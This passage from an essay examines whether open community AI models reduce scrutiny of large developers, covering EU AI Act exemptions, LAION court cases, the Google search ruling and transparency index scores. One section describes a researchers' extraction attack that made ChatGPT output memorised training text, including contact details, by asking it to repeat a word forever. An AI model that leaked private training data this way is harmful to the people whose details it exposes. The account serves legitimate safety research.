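which is 71% of the threshold. BLOOM, Olmo 3 and Covenant-72B used far less. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, on the other hand, used about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly four times the threshold, and Grok 4 used about 50 times as much as the threshold. The exemption therefore covers today's community models but not the largest companies' main models. Large firms can still benefit from it when they release smaller models, and a future Apertus with twice the compute would lose it.

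The exemptions also depend on the licence. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, notes that under the Act a free and open-source licence must let users freely access, use, modify and redistribute the model. He found it credible that Meta calls its Llama models open source partly because of the exemptions. But Llama's licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission, and the European Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude licences with such limits. Calling Llama open source may therefore have helped Meta more in public debate than in law.

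Kai Zenner, an adviser at the European Parliament, said the Act contained conflicting definitions of open-source AI, according to The Decoder's *Meta accused of open washing AI models clashing with open source purists*. Meta objected to the yes-or-no definition proposed by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software. Meta argued that large language models are so costly and complex that there should be degrees of openness, and that developers should decide for themselves what to release.

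Several groups with different interests lobbied on these rules. Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* describes how two European start-ups, Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha, pressured the French and German governments. Mistral's head of EU relations, Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, helped persuade France to oppose regulating foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other products depend. He also helped initiate an open letter against the Act signed by 150 European companies. A later letter asked for more consistent AI rules across the EU and stressed open-source models. Meta was the only big name in AI to sign it, according to GZERO Media's *Meta and Co. ask EU to sync on AI laws*.

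Community groups lobbied as well. In July 2023 EleutherAI and LAION, a German non-profit that publishes training data, joined the software platforms Hugging Face and GitHub in asking for lighter duties on open-source developers. GitHub belongs to Microsoft, so a large firm and volunteer groups made the same request. The volunteers had a good reason, since a group with no legal staff may give up on a release if it must produce the same paperwork as Google. But their support also made it easier to present the exemption as protection for small developers.

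The final Act gave these groups more of what they wanted than it gave those who opposed any regulation of foundation models. This episode is good evidence that companies used openness as an argument and that community groups supported a version of that argument. But the Act did not exempt large developers' most powerful models, so the episode is only weak evidence that those developers escaped scrutiny.

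However, open-weight companies have been slower to accept the EU's preferred method of complying with its AI Act, which is to sign the Act's code of practice. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) recorded which of 13 companies had signed. Of the five whose main model was open-weight, only IBM had. Of the eight whose main model was closed, six had signed in full and xAI in part. Openness may not be the reason, because three of the four open-weight companies that had not signed are based in China or Israel. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act, but have to show their compliance another way.

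Critics of the exemptions differ on what should replace them. Atkinson (2025), in *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*, argues that open-source developers should meet the same standards as everyone else, with a narrow exception for genuine non-commercial research. That exception would probably protect a university project like Apertus but not Meta. The European think tank Open Future, responding to Widder and colleagues in *AI and the Commons* (2024), agrees that openness can help to concentrate power but considers it worth preserving because it can also challenge that power. Open Future wants the EU to invest in public compute for open research, which would make open developers less dependent on companies whose interests differ from theirs.

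### Data collected by non-profits

In *AI Data Laundering* (2022), the technology writer Andy Baio described a different way for companies to benefit from open projects. Researchers at universities and non-profits collect huge numbers of images or videos from the web for non-commercial purposes and publish them as a data set, often under an open licence. A company then trains a commercial model on the data. If photographers or artists object, the company can reply that it did not collect their work. Nieman Lab's *AI Data Laundering* (2022) quotes Baio's conclusion that outsourcing this work "allows corporations to avoid accountability and potential legal liability".

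Baio's main example was LAION, a non-profit whose largest data set lists the web addresses and captions of more than five billion images. The British start-up Stability AI helped pay for LAION's computing and used part of the data for its image generator, Stable Diffusion. Baio also cited a much larger company, Meta, which had trained a video generator on WebVid-10M, an academic data set of 10.7 million clips. He wrote that Willison built a tool for browsing the clips and found that all of them came from the stock-footage company Shutterstock, with the watermarks still visible.

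German courts have since ruled on part of the argument. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION for copying one of his pictures while building its data set. In September 2024 a regional court in Hamburg dismissed the case because German copyright law lets research organisations copy works to analyse them. The law withholds this right from an organisation if a company has decisive influence over it and gets preferential access to its results. Kneschke had not shown that any company had this influence and access at LAION, and the court did not think it mattered that companies could also use the published data.

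Hamburg's higher regional court upheld the result in December 2025. It relied on the research exception and also on a broader one, which lets anyone, including companies, copy works for automated analysis unless the owner has opted out in a machine-readable form. If Stability AI could lawfully have copied the same pictures itself, it gained little legal protection by leaving the copying to LAION. A non-profit is still useful to companies for works whose owners have opted out, because the opt-out does not bind research organisations. The courts ruled on how LAION built its data set and did not decide whether a company may train a commercial model on it.

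LAION's role did not stop the picture agency Getty Images from suing Stability AI directly either. Getty lost most of its British case in 2025, but for reasons unrelated to LAION's non-profit status. Developers that collect their own data have also faced lawsuits. Anthropic, for instance, agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case.

Published data sets also make it easier to catch a company using other people's work. Willison could identify the Shutterstock clips because WebVid-10M's list of clips was public, and Kneschke could find his photograph because LAION's list was public too. Outsiders can rarely check a company's data this way. Wan and colleagues found that eight of the 13 companies disclosed nothing about the basic properties of their training data, such as its size and languages. Only IBM named the sources of the data it had licensed. Wan and colleagues suggest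 that copyright lawsuits give developers a reason to keep this information secret.

The practice Baio describes occurred in 2022 at one start-up and one large firm. How common it is among large developers now is unknown, because they don't disclose where most of their data comes from. When it happens, the company's data is easier to examine because the non-profit is open, though the non-profit's legal status may make the company harder to sue.

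### The Google search ruling and apparent competition

A judge or competition authority may leave a dominant firm alone if new rivals seem likely to weaken it. Open models could encourage this by making the AI market look more competitive than it is. The best-documented case for testing this idea is the US government's lawsuit over Google Search. In 2024 Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly, mainly through exclusive contracts that made it the default search engine on phones and in browsers. He decided on remedies in September 2025.

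The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) gave different reasons for its decision on each of the main remedies, but the ruling soon became known as one in which AI saved Google. Bloomberg Law's *Google Saved From Breakup in Antitrust Case by AI Threat* (2025) reported that Google avoided the most severe outcomes because Judge Mehta thought AI already threatened its business.

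The government wanted Google to sell Chrome, its web browser. Mehta gave several reasons for refusing, and AI was not one of them:

- The government had not shown that milder remedies would fail.
- Google's success owed much to lawful conduct, such as the quality of its search engine, so the link between the illegal contracts and its dominance was too weak to justify a breakup.
- More than 80% of Chrome's monthly users lived outside the United States, the market at issue.
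- Chrome relied so heavily on Google's systems that a sale would probably make it worse.

AI did matter to his decision on Google's payments to companies that distribute its search engine. These payments exceeded $26 billion in 2021, and the government wanted to ban nearly all of them. Mehta agreed that a ban could open the market, but his main objections were that browser makers, phone makers and mobile networks would lose income, and that consumers could face higher prices and less innovation as a result. Mozilla feared that its Firefox browser might go out of business.

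He added that letting the payments continue was "more palatable now than when the liability phase concluded". By then, investors were putting hundreds of billions of dollars into AI products that threatened traditional search, and he thought the companies behind them were better placed to compete with Google than almost any search company had been in decades. He also did not want to put Google at a disadvantage in a highly competitive field.

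These rivals were commercial companies. In the part of the opinion on AI competition, Mehta discussed Anthropic, DeepSeek, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Perplexity, xAI and the search company DuckDuckGo. He cited OpenAI's $40 billion funding round as evidence that AI firms had plenty of capital. Tech Policy Press' *How AI Upended a Historic Antitrust Case Against Google* quotes a count in which the ruling names OpenAI 30 times, Perplexity 24 times and Anthropic six. Community models played no part in Mehta's reasoning about the payments, so the case does not support the claim that they reduced the pressure on Google.

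Open-weight models from large companies played a small part. Mehta noted that Perplexity adapts models from companies such as Meta and DeepSeek rather than pre-training its own. Those models helped Perplexity enter the market and become one of the rivals he counted. A community model could do the same if a successful company built its product on it.

Mehta also extended some of the remedies because of AI. The ban on exclusive contracts covers Google's AI app, Gemini, as well as its search engine, and Google must share some search data with qualified competitors. Mehta rejected Google's argument that AI had already made search competitive, noting that, as far as he knew, Microsoft's Bing had added AI without gaining market share. Google must also disclose significant changes to its advertising auctions, and a technical committee will help enforce the judgment. *Antitrust Remedies in United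 States v. Google* (Badini, 2025) reports that the final judgment of December 2025 lasts six years. The case therefore increased scrutiny of Google even though the payments continued.

Some critics thought Mehta should have worried more about Google's power in AI. Brennan (2025), in *Decision in US vs. Google Gets it Wrong on Generative AI*, argues that the company can use its search monopoly to dominate AI. The government initially wanted Google to sell its stakes in rival AI companies, including Anthropic. Mehta also refused to make Google report its investments, because he saw no connection between them and its illegal contracts. That refusal left the public with less information about Google's ties to other AI developers, but it did not depend on the existence of open models.

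Mehta said he was prepared to reconsider the payment ban if the other remedies did not restore enough competition. The ruling's leniency may be temporary if the AI rivals don't provide that competition. Still, one American ruling is weak evidence of how other competition authorities act. Some may have taken open models into account when deciding not to investigate, and such decisions leave much less of a public record.

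### Which models researchers study

Researchers have good reasons to prefer open models. They can look inside them, repeat an experiment years later and, with a fully open model, check the result against the training data. A company can change or withdraw a closed model at any time. Goldman, in *Experts call for legal 'safe harbor'*, reports on a paper in which 23 researchers and other specialists found that companies' terms of service often prohibit research into a model's vulnerabilities. They named OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta and Midjourney, and asked companies to promise not to sue good-faith researchers or suspend their accounts.

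Cost also makes frontier systems harder to study. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* points out that groups without the compute to check claims about these systems can still study smaller models. Companies can help by giving researchers free use of their models, and Wan and colleagues found that five of the 13 companies disclosed doing so. A scientist who would have to pay for Claude, and accept terms that forbid some of the most interesting tests, may well choose to study Olmo for free.

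To find out whether this leads researchers to neglect popular models, one could compare each model's share of the research with its share of use:

attention ratio = share of papers that study a model ÷ share of use

Google's estimates of daily queries in March 2025, cited in Mehta's opinion, give an idea of use: 1.2 billion for ChatGPT, more than 200 million for Meta AI, about 140 million for Gemini, 75 million for xAI's Grok, 50 million for DeepSeek and 30 million for Perplexity. ChatGPT thus had about 71% of the total for these six services. Nobody seems to have published a matching count of papers, but if, hypothetically, 35% of the relevant papers studied the models behind ChatGPT, its attention ratio would be 0.35 ÷ 0.71, or about 0.5.

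Even an accurate count would not show whether open models reduce scrutiny of large developers. A low ratio for ChatGPT could mean that open models had drawn researchers away from it, or that open models had made extra research possible, such as the comparison of Olmo 2 with brain activity, which required an open model.

The right comparison also depends on the research question. Researchers can learn a lot about how language models store facts by studying a small open model. But to find out whether ChatGPT gives dangerous advice to teenagers, they have to test ChatGPT itself, because the answer depends on OpenAI's further training, filters and hidden instructions. Neglect of popular models is therefore most worrying in research on the effects of particular products.

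Open community models could plausibly draw attention away from large developers, but the evidence for this is the weakest of the four. Many obstacles to studying closed models come from the companies' own rules and prices, which would still exist without community models. A legal safe harbour or free access for researchers would do more to remove these obstacles than having fewer open models.

### How open models help outsiders examine closed ones

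Researchers can develop a test on an open model and then use it on a closed one. In 2023 a team from Google DeepMind and several universities did this to find out how much training text language models reveal. They had to distinguish memorised passages from fluent text that was not in the training data. They began with models whose training data was public, including EleutherAI's Pythia, so that they could compare the output with that data and confirm which passages were copies.

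The team then tested ChatGPT. Its training data is secret, so they compared its output with a huge collection of web pages instead. When they told ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever, it eventually began to produce other text, some of which matched the web pages word for word. For about $200 in fees, the team recovered more than 10,000 memorised passages, some with people's contact details.

Here a community model directly helped the team scrutinize a leading developer. Without public training data, the team could not have checked its method so thoroughly, and almost any university could have afforded the later test on ChatGPT. But the team also needed access to ChatGPT, which OpenAI could have blocked. Some team members also worked for one of OpenAI's main competitors, which may have helped them in ways that outsiders could not copy.

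*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor et al., 2024) argued that open weights make safety research and outside checks easier. It proposed judging an open model by its marginal risk, meaning the harm it adds to what people can already do with closed models and other tools. The paper is now mainly of historical interest, because both open and closed models have become much more capable. The advantage for research remains, but a release that added little risk in 2024 could add more today.

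Open models help least with information that only a company has, such as how many people use its product, what they use it for and how often it harms them. Widder and colleagues conclude that openness alone does not solve the problem of oversight. The AI Now Institute takes a similar view and calls for laws requiring public audits and outside examination, and for public funding with conditions such as open licences. It also cites EleutherAI as a community group that has had a positive effect, so its call for regulation does not imply criticism of such groups.

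### Disclosure scores for open and closed developers

Fully open models could also set a standard for disclosure. If the Swiss universities can publish their data sources, code and training records, a journalist or legislator can ask why OpenAI does not. The Foundation Model Transparency Index gives some idea of whether large developers respond to such examples. Researchers at Stanford and other universities award one point for each of 100 kinds of information a company publishes about its main model. In 2025 seven companies submitted their own reports, and the researchers compiled them for another six.

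The index classes a company as business-focused if it offers its model to software developers but has no consumer app.

| Company | Main model | Business-focused | Score in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Open-weight | Yes | 95 |
| Writer | Closed | Yes | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | Open-weight | Yes | 66 |
| Anthropic | Closed | No | 46 |
| Google | Closed | No | 41 |
| Amazon | Closed | Yes | 39 |
| OpenAI | Closed | No | 35 |
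| DeepSeek | Open-weight | No | 32 |
| Meta | Open-weight | No | 31 |
| Alibaba | Open-weight | No | 26 |
| Mistral | Closed | No | 18 |
| Midjourney | Closed | No | 14 |
| xAI | Closed | No | 14 |

The five open-weight developers average 50 points and the eight closed ones about 35. Wan and colleagues conclude that openness goes along with transparency but does not guarantee it. The scores support an even more cautious reading, because IBM accounts for most of the difference. Without IBM, the open-weight average falls to 39. The median open-weight developer, DeepSeek, scores 32, which is below the closed developers' median of 37.

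A company's type of customer seems to matter more for disclosure than whether it publishes its model weights. Among the business-focused companies, the two open-weight developers average about 81 points and the two closed ones about 56. Among the rest, open-weight developers average 30 and closed ones 28. Publishing weights therefore goes with hardly any more disclosure of other information among companies with consumer apps, which include nearly all the best-known developers. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers ask more questions because they take on some of a model's risks when they build a product on it. But with only 13 companies, one unusual score can change any of these averages.

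The open-weight companies' advantage is clearest in disclosing how they built their models. IBM received all 34 points for this, while OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI received at most three each. However, only IBM released code that outsiders could use to train its model. None of the 13 companies disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it used to advertise its model, so outsiders can't tell how much of a high score is due to test questions appearing in the training data.

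The 2025 index includes no community models because it excludes non-profit and academic developers. The first edition, in 2023, included one because it scored the company Hugging Face on BLOOMZ, a version of BLOOM further trained to follow instructions. According to VentureBeat's *How transparent are AI models?*, BLOOMZ and Meta's Llama 2 had the two highest scores, ahead of GPT-4, though the top score was only 54%.

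The average transparency score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025. If community models had raised the standard for everyone, scores should have kept rising as more of these models appeared. Meta, the leader in 2023 with 54 points, scored 60 in 2024 and only 31 in 2025. Part of the 2025 drop comes from stricter questions, since only nine of the 100 stayed the same. But some companies also stopped publishing information they had previously disclosed. AI21 Labs, for example, reported its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

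Direct requests appear to have increased disclosure more than the example set by open models. In 2024 Stanford CRFM researchers began asking companies to prepare reports, and the companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 questions each, which explains much of that year's rise in transparency. But companies can refuse, and Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the share that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. A legal duty to publish, such as the AI Act's required summary of training data, does not depend on companies' agreement.

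Fully open models such as Olmo and Apertus show that developers can disclose much more than most companies do. The largest companies have not followed their example so far, although disclosure might have fallen further without these models. There is also no sign in the index that open models reduced disclosure.

### What a causal study would compare

None of this research measures how much scrutiny the large developers would have faced without community models. The index compares open and closed companies, which differ in many other ways. The studies of lobbying and court cases show what people argued, but legislators and judges might have reached the same decisions for other reasons.

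The easiest effect to measure would be whether open models draw attention away from closed ones. Good open models arrived at different times in fields such as text, images, speech and video. A researcher could count independent tests of closed models in each field before and after a strong community model appeared, using fields still without one as the comparison, much as Aldighieri and Malpassi used universities still waiting for a computer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that tests of closed models rose from 20 to 30 a year in fields that gained a community model and from 20 to 45 in the others. The effect would be 10 − 25 = −15 tests a year, suggesting that the open models had drawn attention away. A positive result would suggest that they had helped researchers examine closed models. The study would have to exclude open-weight models from large firms, or analyse them separately, because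 their effect could differ.

The main difficulty is that community groups don't choose their fields at random. They may build models where public interest is already growing, and that interest would also lead to more tests of closed models. A researcher could reduce this problem by using delays to community models that have nothing to do with the field, such as those caused by a supercomputer fault or a long wait for a compute grant.

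For regulation, a researcher could follow each draft of a law and record which duties on large developers disappeared, who asked for the change and whether they cited community models. The EU's files on the AI Act probably contain enough material for this. The researcher would still struggle to say what legislators would have done if BLOOM and EleutherAI's models had not existed. Comparing these laws with those of countries that debated similar rules without much lobbying from open-source groups would help, but few such countries exist, and their laws differ for many other reasons.
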